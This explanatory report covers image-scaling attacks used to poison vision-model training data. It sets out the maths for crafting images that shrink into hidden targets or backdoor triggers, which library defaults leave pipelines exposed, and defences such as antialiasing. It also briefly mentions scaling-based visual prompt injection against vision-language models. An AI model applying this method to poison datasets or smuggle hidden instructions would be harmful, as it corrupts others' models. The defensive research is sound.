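# Data poisoning through image resizing, and why conventional security controls miss it

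## What are image resizing and data poisoning?

Data poisoning is any tampering with the material from which a model learns. Image resizing makes one form of it possible against computer vision systems, which learn from labelled pictures to recognise objects, faces or road signs. Most of these systems shrink every picture to a small fixed size before learning from it. An attacker can alter a picture so that it looks ordinary at full size but turns into a different picture, or shows a hidden mark, when shrunk. A person who checks the full-size file finds nothing wrong, but the model learns from the shrunken version. Researchers call this alteration an image-scaling attack.

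### From photograph to training step

A computer represents an image as a grid of pixels. In an ordinary colour image, each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum), so a pure red pixel is 255, 0, 0 and a white one is 255, 255, 255. A model learns which patterns of these numbers go with which label.

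For example, a developer building a training set might download a photograph of a sheep, 800 pixels wide and 600 high, from a website or find it in a public collection. A person or a program then labels it "sheep". If anyone looks at the picture, they usually do so at this stage.

The photograph is then stored as a compressed file. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, discards detail that people hardly notice, so the pixel values read from the file differ slightly from the originals. PNG keeps every value. The choice of format matters to an attacker who has hidden something in exact pixel values, because lossy compression such as JPEG's can weaken or erase it before training begins. For this reason, *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), which concerns poisoned images in general, treats storage and transmission as a separate stage.

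When training starts, software decodes the file back into a grid, here 480,000 pixels or 1.44 million numbers. A library function then shrinks the grid to the model's input size. At 224 by 224 pixels, 150,528 numbers remain, about a tenth of the original number. The scaling ratio (β in the literature) is the original width or height divided by the new one, here about 3.6 for width and 2.7 for height. The function computes each new pixel from one or more of the old ones. Resizing algorithms differ in which old pixels they use and how much weight they give each.

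Next the software groups the small grid with others, perhaps 32 or 256 of them, into a batch that the hardware can process together. The model predicts a label for each picture in the batch, and the training program compares the predictions with the given labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. The full-size photograph isn't used in training, so anything the model learns about sheep comes from the 224-by-224 grids.

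Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, examined nine well-known models and found that each had a fixed input size. VGG16, VGG19, ResNet and GoogleNet take images of 224 by 224 pixels, AlexNet takes 227 by 227, Inception V3 and V4 take 299 by 299, and LeNet-5, an early digit reader, takes 32 by 32. DAVE-2, a self-driving model, takes 200 by 66. One reason is that images must have the same shape to be stacked into a batch. Another is that some networks, such as VGG19, end in layers with a separate weight for every input number, so the number of inputs to those layers cannot vary between images. A designer could build a network large enough for the biggest image anyone might submit, but Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* that this would be inefficient in both training and use.

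Developers who reuse finished models often need to resize images to fit them. NVIDIA offered sample self-driving models with the 200-by-66 input, but none of the cameras it recommended produced frames of that size. Their frames ranged from 320 by 240 to 1928 by 1208 pixels. Shrinking the whole of the largest frame to fit reduces 2.3 million pixels to 13,200, or one for every 176. Some developers may resize images without ever choosing a method. The sample programs that Xiao and colleagues checked in 2019, for the machine-learning frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, all resized pictures without an explicit instruction from the programmer.

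### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by adding samples or changing existing ones. The idea is older than modern image recognition, and the guide traces it to 2006 work on software that generates signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on examples of spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and wrongly flagged more legitimate messages.

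The owner can usually detect such general damage because the model's accuracy falls. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model behaves normally until its input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker wanted. The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a set of traffic-sign images. The researchers added a small mark to pictures of stop signs, changed the label of those pictures to "speed limit", and trained a model on the result. They did this with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, and each of the three models read more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

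A careful reviewer of that training set could notice two things, the odd yellow square and the stop sign with the wrong label. Clean-label poisoning removes the wrong label. Every altered image keeps its correct label, and the attacker changes only the picture, and only slightly. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, use a version that Shafahi and colleagues had published in 2018. The attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of a dog as a cat. He takes a number of cat pictures and blends the dog faintly into each of them, by the formula

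X′ = α · Z + (1 − α) · X

where X is the cat picture, Z is the dog and α is the strength of the blend. With α at 0.3, a pixel whose value is 100 in the cat picture and 200 in the dog picture becomes 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130. The pictures still show cats and still carry the label "cat". A model that trains on enough of them comes to associate the features of that dog with the class "cat", and the attacker can later submit the dog photograph with no changes at all. There is no trigger in this attack. Its weakness is that a ghost of the dog remains visible in the training pictures to anyone who looks closely.

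Data poisoning is easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which have had more attention. Poisoning changes the model itself, so every copy of the model has the fault. An adversarial example is an input, such as a picture, that someone has altered so that a finished model misclassifies it. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. It doesn't change the model, so removing the altered picture removes the problem.

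### What the reviewer sees and what the model receives

The reviewer sees the image before resizing, and the model receives it afterward. This is normally harmless because resizing algorithms are designed to keep a picture looking the same at a smaller size. They mostly do this with natural photographs, but their designers did not have malicious images in mind.

Xiao, Li and colleagues showed in 2017 that resizing can change what a picture depicts. They used a picture of a sheep, 672 pixels by 224. When a sample program from the Caffe framework shrank it to 224 by 224, it became a picture of a wolf, and the GoogleNet model labelled it "White Wolf". A second sheep picture became a picture of a lynx. The attack works because common resizing algorithms take most of the small picture from a small share of the large picture's pixels, so an attacker can control the result by changing those pixels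 and leaving the rest nearly untouched. In the terms later papers adopted, the original sheep picture is the source image (S), the wolf picture is the target image (T), and the altered file that looks like S but shrinks to T is the attack image (A).

Visual inspection therefore loses much of its value as a defense against poisoning. Xiao and colleagues suggested in the 2017 paper that developers worried little about poisoned data because they trusted people to catch a wrong label by looking at the picture. A doctored file labeled "sheep" passes that check because it shows a sheep. Resizing then turns the image into a wolf, and the model trains on it with the label "sheep".

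This makes the definition of clean-label poisoning a little less clear, because the label is correct for the file but wrong for the resized grid that reaches the model. Reif (2024), in *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*, calls such images clean-label, which is fair from the point of view of a reviewer who sees them before resizing. However, if an attacker uses resizing to hide only the yellow square in the *BadNets* example and still labels the stop sign "speed limit", a reviewer won't see the trigger but can still see that the label is wrong.

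### Where the idea came from

The 2017 paper was a preliminary study, written while tools to automate the making of attack images were still in development, and its samples were PNG files. In the fuller 2019 study, Xiao and colleagues turned the task into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve for any suitable pair of pictures. They tested the results on the default resizing functions of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. Baidu's service, for example, labelled a doctored picture of a sheep "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. All of these tests used models that had already been trained. Xiao and colleagues described poisoning as a scenario in which someone plants doctored pictures in a large public dataset, and wrote that they had no evidence of anyone doing so.

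Two papers from the Technical University of Braunschweig followed in 2020. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues worked out why the attack succeeds and which resizing algorithms allow it. In the second paper, Quiring and Rieck ran the first experiments combining the attack with data poisoning, using both the backdoor from *BadNets* and the dog-in-cat blend. They enlarged the 32-by-32 pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, to 256 by 256 so that the pictures could then be shrunk, and trained a simple network with TensorFlow 1.13. The experiments showed that the combination works, but the set-up was simpler than a production system that handles large natural photographs.

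Later work has mostly built on this base. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, 2023) examines how to find doctored images, and Reif applied the attack to traffic signs, with a trigger that an attacker could reproduce as a real sticker. Rieck said in a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had yet reported an attack outside the laboratory. That statement is now six years old and covers only reported cases, and an attack designed to escape notice could go unreported for a long time.

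### Attacks during training and attacks on a deployed model

An attacker can use the same alteration during a model's training or after its deployment. Against a deployed model, the attacker submits a doctored picture, and the model classifies the resized version. The effect resembles that of an adversarial example, but the cause is the resizing step, and the model may be classifying the picture it receives correctly. As Quiring and colleagues note, the shrunken picture can be a perfect image of another class, so resistance to adversarial examples doesn't protect the model. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) accordingly describes the model and the resizing algorithm as separate targets within one system.

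During training, the attacker uses resizing to get poisoned images past whoever checks the data. Quiring and Rieck consider an insider, an employee who can change the training images but has no control over the training process or the model. This attacker must know the resizing algorithm and the model's input size, which an insider plausibly would. An outside contractor who trains the whole model for a client, however, can poison the data openly because the client never looks at it. The contractor needs resizing only later, to hide the trigger in images that the client might examine once the model is running.

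A backdoor attack involves both training and deployment, because the backdoor has no effect until someone presents the trigger to the finished model. The trigger can be a sticker on a real road sign, so a second doctored file isn't necessary. This report covers the training side, where models learn from pictures whose content changed when software shrank them. Experiments on deployed models are also relevant when they test the resizing step, because the same library functions often shrink the pictures in both training and deployment.

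## How can an image become a different one when it is resized?

Shrinking an image discards most of its data. Software that reduces a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 starts with 802,816 pixels and ends with 50,176. The attack depends on which original pixels the software uses to compute the new ones.

### A row of eight pixels

A single row is enough to show the effect. Take eight pixels, all with the value 200, a light grey:

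200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200

Suppose software shrinks the row to two pixels by reading one pixel in four. It copies the first and the fifth, discards the other six, and returns 200, 200. That is a fair summary of the row. Now an attacker sets the first and fifth pixels to 0, which is black:

0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200

The same method now returns 0, 0. Three-quarters of the row is still light grey, but the shrunken row is completely black.

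A method that averages each block of four pixels returns (0 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 150 for both new pixels, a somewhat darker grey. The attacker has much less control over this method, because changing one pixel in each block can only bring the average to between 150 and about 214. To make both new pixels black, he has to blacken all eight original pixels, which makes the full-size row black too.

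Xiao and colleagues explained the attack in 2017 with a similar example in two dimensions. When nearest-neighbour, the simplest resizing method, shrinks a 4-by-4 grid of pixels to 2 by 2, it copies four pixels and ignores the other twelve. They called the twelve "camouflaging regions" because an attacker can fill them with anything without affecting the result. They described an attacker who starts with the wolf and paints a sheep around it, while later papers describe one who starts with the sheep and plants the wolf in it. Both approaches produce the same kind of file.

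### Resizing as a sliding window

Most resizing methods do something between copying one pixel and averaging a whole block. Quiring and colleagues describe them all as moving a small window of weights along a row of pixels. The set of weights is the kernel, and the number of pixels it spans is the kernel width, σ. For each new pixel, the software multiplies every old pixel under the window by the weight at that position and adds up the results. It then moves the window along by β pixels, where β is the scaling ratio, and computes the next pixel. If a row shrinks to a quarter of its length, β is 4, because the row needs one new pixel for every four old ones.

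As a formula, with s for the old row and d for the new one, the value of new pixel number p is

d(p) = Σ w(p·β − u) · s(u)

where u runs over the positions in the old row and w is the weight, which depends only on the distance between an old pixel and the centre of the window. Libraries differ slightly in where they place the first window.

The nearest-neighbour kernel is one pixel wide and gives that pixel a weight of 1. The bilinear kernel, the usual default in machine-learning frameworks in 2019, is a triangle two pixels wide. Its weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 one pixel away. A bicubic kernel follows a smoother curve over four pixels. Area scaling weights every pixel in a block equally, and its window widens with the block, so it reads every pixel.

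If the window is narrower than the step, it skips some pixels. Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with a bilinear kernel on a row of nine pixels. The centre of the first window falls halfway between the third and fourth pixels, so each gets a weight of one half. The centre of the second falls exactly on the seventh pixel, which gets a weight of 1, while its neighbours lie at the edges of the triangle and get 0. The software therefore uses only three of the nine pixels, and changing any of the other six has no effect on the output.

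### How many pixels count

In a picture the window has a width and a height, and it moves in both directions. Quiring and colleagues give an upper limit for the share of pixels, r, that the software takes into account:

r ≤ (σh · σv) / (βh · βv)

The subscripts h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. The numerator is the number of pixels under one window, and the denominator is the number of old pixels for each new one. When a picture shrinks from 896 by 896 to 224 by 224, both ratios are 4, so nearest-neighbour scaling reads 1/16 of the pixels and a bilinear kernel of width 2 reads at most 4/16. When the windows overlap, the formula gives a number above 1 because it counts some pixels more than once.

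The table gives the limit for square pictures of three sizes, all shrunk to 224 by 224.

| Full-size picture | Scaling ratio | Share read, σ = 1 | Share read, σ = 2 | Share read, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 × 448 | 2 | 1/4 | up to all | up to all |
| 896 × 896 | 4 | 1/16 | up to 1/4 | up to all |
| 1,792 × 1,792 | 8 | 1/64 | up to 1/16 | up to 1/4 |

Doubling the downscaling ratio cuts the share of source pixels that affect the result to a quarter, because the scaler skips more pixels both horizontally and vertically. Doubling the kernel width quadruples that share. An attacker usually can't choose the kernel but can often choose a larger source picture, though Xiao and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a picture of very unusual size may attract attention.

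Ordinary image files are harder to attack than the larger pictures in the table because scaling reads a larger share of their pixels. For the 800-by-600 sheep photograph from the previous section, nearest-neighbour scaling reads about 10% of the pixels and a bilinear kernel reads up to 42%. The largest camera frame for NVIDIA's self-driving model is much easier to attack, since the same methods read only about 0.6% and 2.3% of its pixels.

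The share of pixels the attacker changes matters because, at normal viewing size, the eye blends neighbouring pixels, roughly as the averaging method does. Suppose the attacker hides a black area in a region with a brightness of 200. Changing one pixel in 16 lowers the region's average brightness only to 187.5, but changing one in four lowers it to 150, and the hidden shape begins to show. With nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 8, changing one pixel in 64 is enough, and the average stays near 197.

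Quiring and colleagues show the same trend with a picture that hides a cat. With a window one pixel wide, the cat was invisible at a ratio of 4, but at 1.3 the full-size picture was plainly a mixture of the two images. At a ratio of 1 the picture doesn't shrink and every pixel affects the result, so nothing can be hidden. When they kept the ratio at 4 and widened the window to two pixels, the cat became visible, and at four pixels the attacker had to alter the whole picture. These examples use one pair of images, and the exact point at which a hidden picture shows depends on the pair.

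The limit for a bilinear kernel is "at most" a quarter because some ratios make it behave like nearest-neighbour scaling. If the centre of every window falls exactly on a pixel, the neighbouring pixels get a weight of 0. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, this happened in TensorFlow (1.14) at every whole-number ratio and in OpenCV (4.1), the image library behind Caffe, at every odd ratio. It also happened with the bicubic kernel. So an attacker who can choose the size of the source picture can choose a ratio at which a nominally safer method uses only one pixel per window.

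This also explains how the original wolf-in-sheep picture could work when the formula suggests the attacker had almost no room to hide the wolf. The picture shrank from 672 by 224 pixels to 224 by 224, a ratio of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. For a bilinear kernel the formula gives 4 / 3, which would mean that every pixel could affect the result. But both ratios are odd whole numbers, so if the OpenCV version that Xiao and colleagues used in 2017 placed its windows as version 4.1 does, the software read exactly one pixel in three and ignored the rest.

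### The attacker's two goals

The attack image A has to look like the source image S and shrink to something close to the target image T. Either goal alone is trivial, since an attacker could submit S unchanged to meet the first or an enlarged copy of T to meet the second.

Making A shrink to T is usually easier than keeping A looking like the source picture. In their main experiment, Quiring and colleagues counted a shrunken picture as reaching its target if the target's class was among the VGG19 model's top five predictions. Nearly every resizing method they tested met this standard, and the lowest success rate was 87%. Even area scaling produced the target once they designed an attack for it, but the attack overwrote the source picture. Resizing methods differ mainly in how badly A has to be damaged before it shrinks to T.

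*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), which concerns models that take both pictures and text, uses a looser test. It counts an attack as successful if a model's description of an image omits the hidden content at 512 by 512 pixels but includes it at 64 by 64. This shows that the model's descriptions differ, but not that a person would overlook the content at full size, which an attacker needs when people review the training images.

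For data poisoning, T need not be a completely different picture. To hide a trigger, the attacker shrinks S, draws the trigger on the small version and uses the result as T. Researchers call this a local alteration because it changes only part of the image. With nearest-neighbour scaling, hiding an 8-by-8-pixel trigger in a 224-by-224 picture means changing only 64 of the 802,816 pixels in the full-size file, spread over an area of about 32 by 32 pixels. In the clean-label attack that blends a dog faintly into pictures of cats, the blend is T. This changes the whole picture, but each pixel that affects the resized version changes only a little.

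### Finding the smallest change

Nearest-neighbour scaling makes the attack easy, because the attacker can copy each pixel of T into the position the software will read. Wider kernels compute each new pixel from several old ones, and many different combinations of old pixels give the same result. The 2019 method of Xiao and colleagues uses this freedom to search, among the many full-size images that shrink to T, for the one most like S.

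Quiring and Rieck and most later authors write the problem as follows:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂²

subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε, with every pixel of S + Δ between 0 and 255

Δ is a grid of numbers, the same size as S, with the amount to add to or subtract from each pixel, so the attack image is A = S + Δ. The term ‖Δ‖₂² is the sum of the squares of those numbers and measures how far A departs from S. The function "scale" is the resizing method. The symbol ‖ ‖∞ is the largest single difference, so the first condition requires every pixel of the shrunken picture to be within ε of the corresponding pixel of T. The last condition keeps the values within the range that an 8-bit image can store.

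The tolerance ε is usually small. Quiring and Rieck set it to 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Xiao and colleagues allowed 1% of the range, or about 2.5. Quiring and colleagues started at 1 and raised the limit in steps, to as much as 50, wherever the solver found no solution. They did this because sometimes a single row or column of an image needed a higher limit than the rest.

Squaring the changes penalizes one large change more than several small ones. Suppose a new pixel has to fall from 200 to 100, and two old pixels each contribute to it with a weight of one half. The attacker could lower one of them by 200, which gives a squared change of 200² = 40,000. Lowering both by 100 has the same effect on the output, but the squared changes add up to only 20,000, so the solver lowers both.

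If the weights are unequal, the pixel with the larger weight changes more. With weights of ¾ and ¼, the solution with the smallest total squared change lowers the first pixel by 120, to 80, and the second by 40, to 160. The new pixel is then ¾ × 80 + ¼ × 160 = 100, as required, and the total squared change is 120² + 40² = 16,000. If the target were 20, changing the pixels in the same 3:1 ratio would push the first below 0, which an image file can't store, so the solver sets it to 0 and lowers the second to 80.

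How much an attacker must alter the original image to change a new pixel depends on how evenly the resizing method spreads its weights. Lowering a new pixel by 100 requires squared changes to the old pixels that add up to at least 10,000 if one old pixel determines it, 20,000 if two contribute equally, and 40,000 if four do. In general, the minimum is the square of the desired change divided by the sum of the squared weights, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its range and no windows overlap. A wider kernel generally forces the attacker to alter the image more because more old pixels contribute to each new one.

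The sum of squares only roughly measures what people notice. A dark dot in a clear sky adds as much to the sum as an equal change in a patch of grass, where it would be much harder to spot. The method finds the attack image closest to S by this measure, but that image may still not deceive anyone. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs of pictures suit the attack badly. In their extreme case, a white source with a black target, any solution the solver finds leaves dark dots scattered over a white picture.

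Xiao and colleagues also describe a weaker form of the attack, in which the attacker chooses the target image T but doesn't care which picture hides it. The full-size image then tends to be meaningless. Quiring and colleagues leave this form aside because a reviewer would easily notice it, so it would be of little use for poisoning a training set that people check.

### Why the problem splits into rows and columns

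Written out in full, the problem for a single 896-by-896 colour picture has 2.4 million unknown numbers. It is manageable because resizing is a linear operation. Every new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones, and the weights depend on the sizes and the method but not on what the picture shows. Apart from rounding, two tables of weights describe the whole operation:

D = L · A · R

A is the full-size image, D is the shrunken output, and L and R are matrices, or tables of numbers, that hold the kernel weights. If an image m pixels high and n wide shrinks to m′ by n′, L has m′ rows and m columns, and R has n rows and n′ columns. Multiplying by R shrinks the image horizontally, and multiplying by L shrinks it vertically. The eight-pixel row in the example shrinks only horizontally, so it needs only R, which has eight rows and two columns. For the method that reads one pixel in four, R has a 1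 in the first row of the first column, a 1 in the fifth row of the second column, and 0 everywhere else. For the averaging method, each column has four entries of ¼.

Xiao and colleagues give an example from Pillow, a Python imaging library. When its bilinear method shrinks four pixels to two, the weights for the first new pixel are 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 0, and those for the second are 0, 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The two windows overlap, so the middle pixels count toward both results, which limits what an attacker can produce. To make the first new pixel black, he has to set the first three old pixels to 0. The second new pixel then depends only on the last old one and can't rise above 3/7 × 255, or about 109. He therefore can't produce black next to white at this size, however much he changes the source. Such conflicts help explain the 87% success rate mentioned above for the bilinear method in Pillow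 6.0, where the solver found no solution for some pairs of pictures. When windows don't overlap, the attacker can always reach the target by setting every pixel in a window to the desired value, though the change may be obvious.

The imaging libraries that Xiao and colleagues examined shrink a picture in two passes, first horizontally and then vertically, so an attacker can work backward through the passes. The attacker first shrinks S horizontally to get an intermediate picture with the height of S and the width of T, then finds the smallest change to this picture that makes it shrink vertically to T. Finally, the attacker finds the smallest change to S that makes it shrink horizontally to the altered intermediate picture.

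Each of these two problems splits into smaller ones. The vertical pass shrinks each column independently, so the solver can treat the columns one at a time, and it can do the same with the rows in the horizontal pass. The three colours are also independent. For each colour in a picture that shrinks from 896 by 896 to 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker solves 224 column problems and 896 row problems, each with at most 896 unknowns.

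Xiao and colleagues note that the work needed to solve this type of problem grows at least with the square of the number of unknowns. At that rate, the split reduces the work for this picture by a factor of about 700. They accept a slight loss of precision, since finding the best solution for each pass in turn doesn't always give the best solution for both together.

The small problems are of a standard kind called quadratic programming. In the form of the attack that matters here, they are also convex, so any minimum a solver finds is the smallest change possible for that row or column. An attacker therefore needs little skill in image processing. In Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms*, a student at University College London describes how their group reproduced the attack for a course assignment. They worked from the mathematics in the 2019 paper without consulting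 the source code that Xiao and colleagues had released.

### Targeted aliasing

The attack exploits a weakness that engineers knew about long before anyone used it against machine learning. The weakness appears whenever someone records a rapidly changing signal at too few points. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), an article by the security company Trail of Bits, compares this to a person grabbing pieces of a patterned ribbon at regular intervals as it moves past. If the pattern changes faster than the person can grab, the pieces may suggest a quite different pattern.

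In an image, the signal is brightness, and its frequency is the rate at which light and dark alternate from pixel to pixel. Fine stripes have a high frequency, and a gradual change across the sky has a low one. A row of one-pixel stripes that alternate between 0 (black) and 200 (light grey) looks from a distance like an even grey of about 100. If a resizing method keeps only every fourth pixel, all the pixels it keeps are the same shade, so the shrunken row is solid black or solid light grey, depending on where the method starts. Neither resembles the original. This kind of false pattern is called aliasing.

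The Nyquist–Shannon theorem gives the condition for avoiding it:

fT ≥ 2 · fmax

Here fT is the sampling rate, the number of samples the software takes per pixel of the original image, and fmax is the highest frequency in that image. Recovering a pattern from samples requires at least two samples for each repetition of its finest detail. Below that rate, different patterns can produce identical samples.

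The altered row of eight pixels violates the condition. Its black dots repeat every four pixels, so even the slowest part of the pattern would require a sample every two pixels, but the method takes one every four. An all-black row would also give 0, 0, so nobody could tell from those two numbers which row produced them.

Resizing software is supposed to guard against this by smoothing the picture before sampling it, which removes detail too fine for the smaller size. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026), which deals with a different use of altered images, likewise describes resizing as an antialiasing filter followed by a step that keeps only some of the pixels. In the methods discussed here, the kernel does the smoothing, but only for the pixels it covers. When the ratio grows and the window stays the same width, more of the picture lies between the windows and is never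 smoothed.

Quiring and colleagues identify the combination of large sampling steps and a narrow smoothing kernel as the root cause of the attack. Sampling would be harmless if the smoothing before it gave every pixel enough weight, and a narrow kernel does no harm if the image hardly shrinks. They call the attack "targeted aliasing". Ordinary aliasing produces a false pattern by accident, depending on the scene and where the sampling starts. The attacker instead chooses the false pattern by placing detail exactly where the software will sample.

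The altered pixels lie at regular intervals because the samples do. Quiring showed in later work that they form a grid whose spacing follows the scaling ratio, and some detectors look for this grid. If the ratio isn't a whole number, the spacing varies. At the sheep photograph's horizontal ratio of 3.6, some steps are three pixels long and others four. Wider kernels produce small clusters of altered pixels instead of single ones, but the clusters still follow the grid.

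If insufficient smoothing makes the attack possible, better smoothing should stop it without any change to the model. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that switching on antialiasing in the resizing software stopped the attacks it tried. Quiring and colleagues found the same dependence on the kernel in three imaging libraries. They argue that their analysis extends to methods they didn't test, because any resizing method is vulnerable if it gives a high weight to a small enough share of the pixels. A developer can check this from the kernel and the scaling ratio, without building an attack image.

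### What the attacker has to know

The optimisation problem contains only two pictures, a resizing method and a tolerance. The attacker therefore doesn't need the model's weights, its design or the rest of its training data, as he would for many other attacks on machine learning. This is particularly useful for poisoning, because the model may not exist yet when he prepares the images. Whether the finished model learns what he wants depends on the kind of poisoning and the number of altered images.

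The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the exact output size, because L and R depend on both. For example, the altered row of eight pixels becomes solid black when shrunk to two pixels, but if software shrinks it to four by reading every second pixel, the result is 0, 200, 0, 200.

The result also depends on the library, because two libraries can implement a method of the same name differently. According to formulas that Quiring and colleagues took from the source code, bilinear scaling in TensorFlow 1.14 placed its first window on the first pixel of such a row, while bilinear scaling in OpenCV 4.1 placed it between the second and third. TensorFlow would have shrunk the altered row to 0, 0. OpenCV would have read only untouched pixels and returned 200, 200.

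Xiao and colleagues list cropping, blurring, rotation and colour changes as steps that can spoil an attack if they happen before resizing. Cropping moves the grid of sampled pixels, and blurring mixes the altered pixels with their neighbours. An attacker who knows the exact steps can often allow for them when calculating which pixels to alter, but has to find out what each step is first.

There are few possible resizing settings, however, because a few libraries offer a few methods each, and many developers reuse public models whose input sizes anyone can look up. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that an outsider could also work out the settings of a running service. They considered 100 output sizes, two libraries and three methods, or 600 combinations, and tested four combinations per picture. This took 150 pictures and a few minutes, and gave them usable settings for all four commercial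 services they studied.

This kind of probing requires a system that returns output, and a private training pipeline returns nothing to someone who only contributes pictures. An outsider would have to guess how the pipeline resizes pictures, or probe a product the same company had already released and hope that it resizes them the same way.

Newer systems have made the guess harder in some respects. Trail of Bits wrote in 2025 that fixed input sizes had become less common, although the software around a model may still shrink large pictures. Its researchers had to identify the resizing method and its implementation separately for each product they attacked. However, *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) found strong signs, from outside the system, that OpenAI's GPT-4o resized pictures to a single fixed size.

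## Which training pipelines are exposed?

A training pipeline is exposed when it shrinks pictures with a method that skips pixels and an attacker can predict which pixels the method reads. Whether the method skips pixels depends mostly on the line of code that resizes the pictures and on the library version. Developers often keep the default resizing setting, so the defaults of a few libraries matter a great deal. Predicting the pixels is harder in training than in a finished product, because training programs often crop pictures at random.

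### Kernel widths in 2019 and 2020

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three imaging libraries and recorded how many pixels each method's kernel spans in one direction. The table describes the libraries as they were in 2019–2020, and β is the scaling ratio.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
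| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

OpenCV and TensorFlow used a fixed window width for every method except area scaling, so their windows left gaps once the scaling ratio exceeded that width. Pillow widened the window with the ratio for every method except nearest-neighbour. When a picture shrank from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, the bilinear window stayed two pixels wide in OpenCV and TensorFlow but grew to eight in Pillow. Pillow's windows then overlapped and covered the whole picture.

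Caffe and DeepLearning4j resized images with OpenCV, PyTorch and Keras with Pillow, and TensorFlow with its own functions. Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all used bilinear scaling by default, but this left Caffe and TensorFlow users exposed while giving PyTorch users a good deal of protection. Using Pillow did not by itself make a pipeline safe, because developers who called Pillow 6.0 directly, without PyTorch, got nearest-neighbour scaling by default, which is the easiest method to attack.

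Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* (2020) describes a small trial comparing OpenCV and Pillow, run by a security tester who had built a classifier called Husky AI. The tester hid a picture of a husky inside another picture. Resizing it to 128 by 128 pixels produced the husky with OpenCV's default settings but not with Pillow's. Husky AI had originally used OpenCV, and the tester had switched away from it early on without knowing that this would block the attack. However, the trial used only one picture, and a picture built for OpenCV's sampling positions can fail in another library simply because that library samples different positions. Pillow had also changed its default from nearest-neighbour to bicubic in version 7.0, in January 2020.

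### Current defaults

OpenCV still uses bilinear scaling by default, according to a tutorial for a pre-release version of OpenCV 5.0's JavaScript edition. The tutorial recommends area scaling for shrinking pictures and bilinear or bicubic for enlarging them, so a developer who shrinks a picture without choosing a method gets one recommended for enlarging. If the bilinear kernel works as it did in version 4.1, OpenCV reads one pixel in 25 when it shrinks a picture to a fifth of its width and height.

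TensorFlow has had an antialiasing option since version 2.0 (September 2019), but the documentation for that version shows it off by default. TensorFlow's documentation lists the same default for the Keras resize function. With the option on, TensorFlow widens the kernel when it shrinks a picture, much as Pillow does. Developers can fix the problem by setting this one argument, but they have to know about it.

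TensorFlow has also changed its sampling positions since Quiring and colleagues examined it. In a documentation example that shrinks five rows of pixels to three without antialiasing, the first new row takes two-thirds of its value from the first old row and one-third from the second. Version 1.14 would have copied the first row unchanged, because it placed its first window exactly on that row. The new result fits the formula that OpenCV 4.1 used, which places the windows symmetrically about the middle of the image.

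At a ratio of 4, an attack image built for TensorFlow 1.14 has no effect in the newer version or in OpenCV 4.1. The new placement also reads a quarter of the pixels at that ratio, up from a sixteenth. But at odd whole-number ratios, it still reads only one pixel per window, as OpenCV 4.1 did.

PyTorch has changed the most. Its image library, torchvision, accepts pictures as Pillow images or as tensors, the grids of numbers on which models compute. Older versions always antialiased Pillow images but antialiased tensors only if the developer requested it. A developer who converted a picture to a tensor before resizing it was therefore exposed by default, while one who resized it first was protected, even though their programs looked almost identical. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *Resize*, antialiasing became the default for both forms in torchvision 0.17, released in January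 2024. The change covers every torchvision transform that resizes, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, a software-security company.

The documentation gives consistency between the two forms as the reason for the change and doesn't mention attacks. The change doesn't protect older installations or code that explicitly turns antialiasing off for tensors. The antialiasing setting also has no effect on nearest-neighbour scaling in either form. According to PyTorch, Pillow always antialiases bilinear and bicubic scaling and offers no way to switch this off.

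| Function | Version | Default method | Antialiasing by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV resize | 5.0 pre-release | Bilinear | No, if unchanged since 4.1 |
| TensorFlow tf.image.resize | 2.0 (September 2019) | Bilinear | No |
| Keras resize operation | Keras 3 | Bilinear | No |
| torchvision Resize, tensors | Before 0.17 | Bilinear | No |
| torchvision Resize, tensors | 0.17 (January 2024) and later | Bilinear | Yes |
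| torchvision Resize, Pillow images | Before and after 0.17 | Bilinear | Yes |

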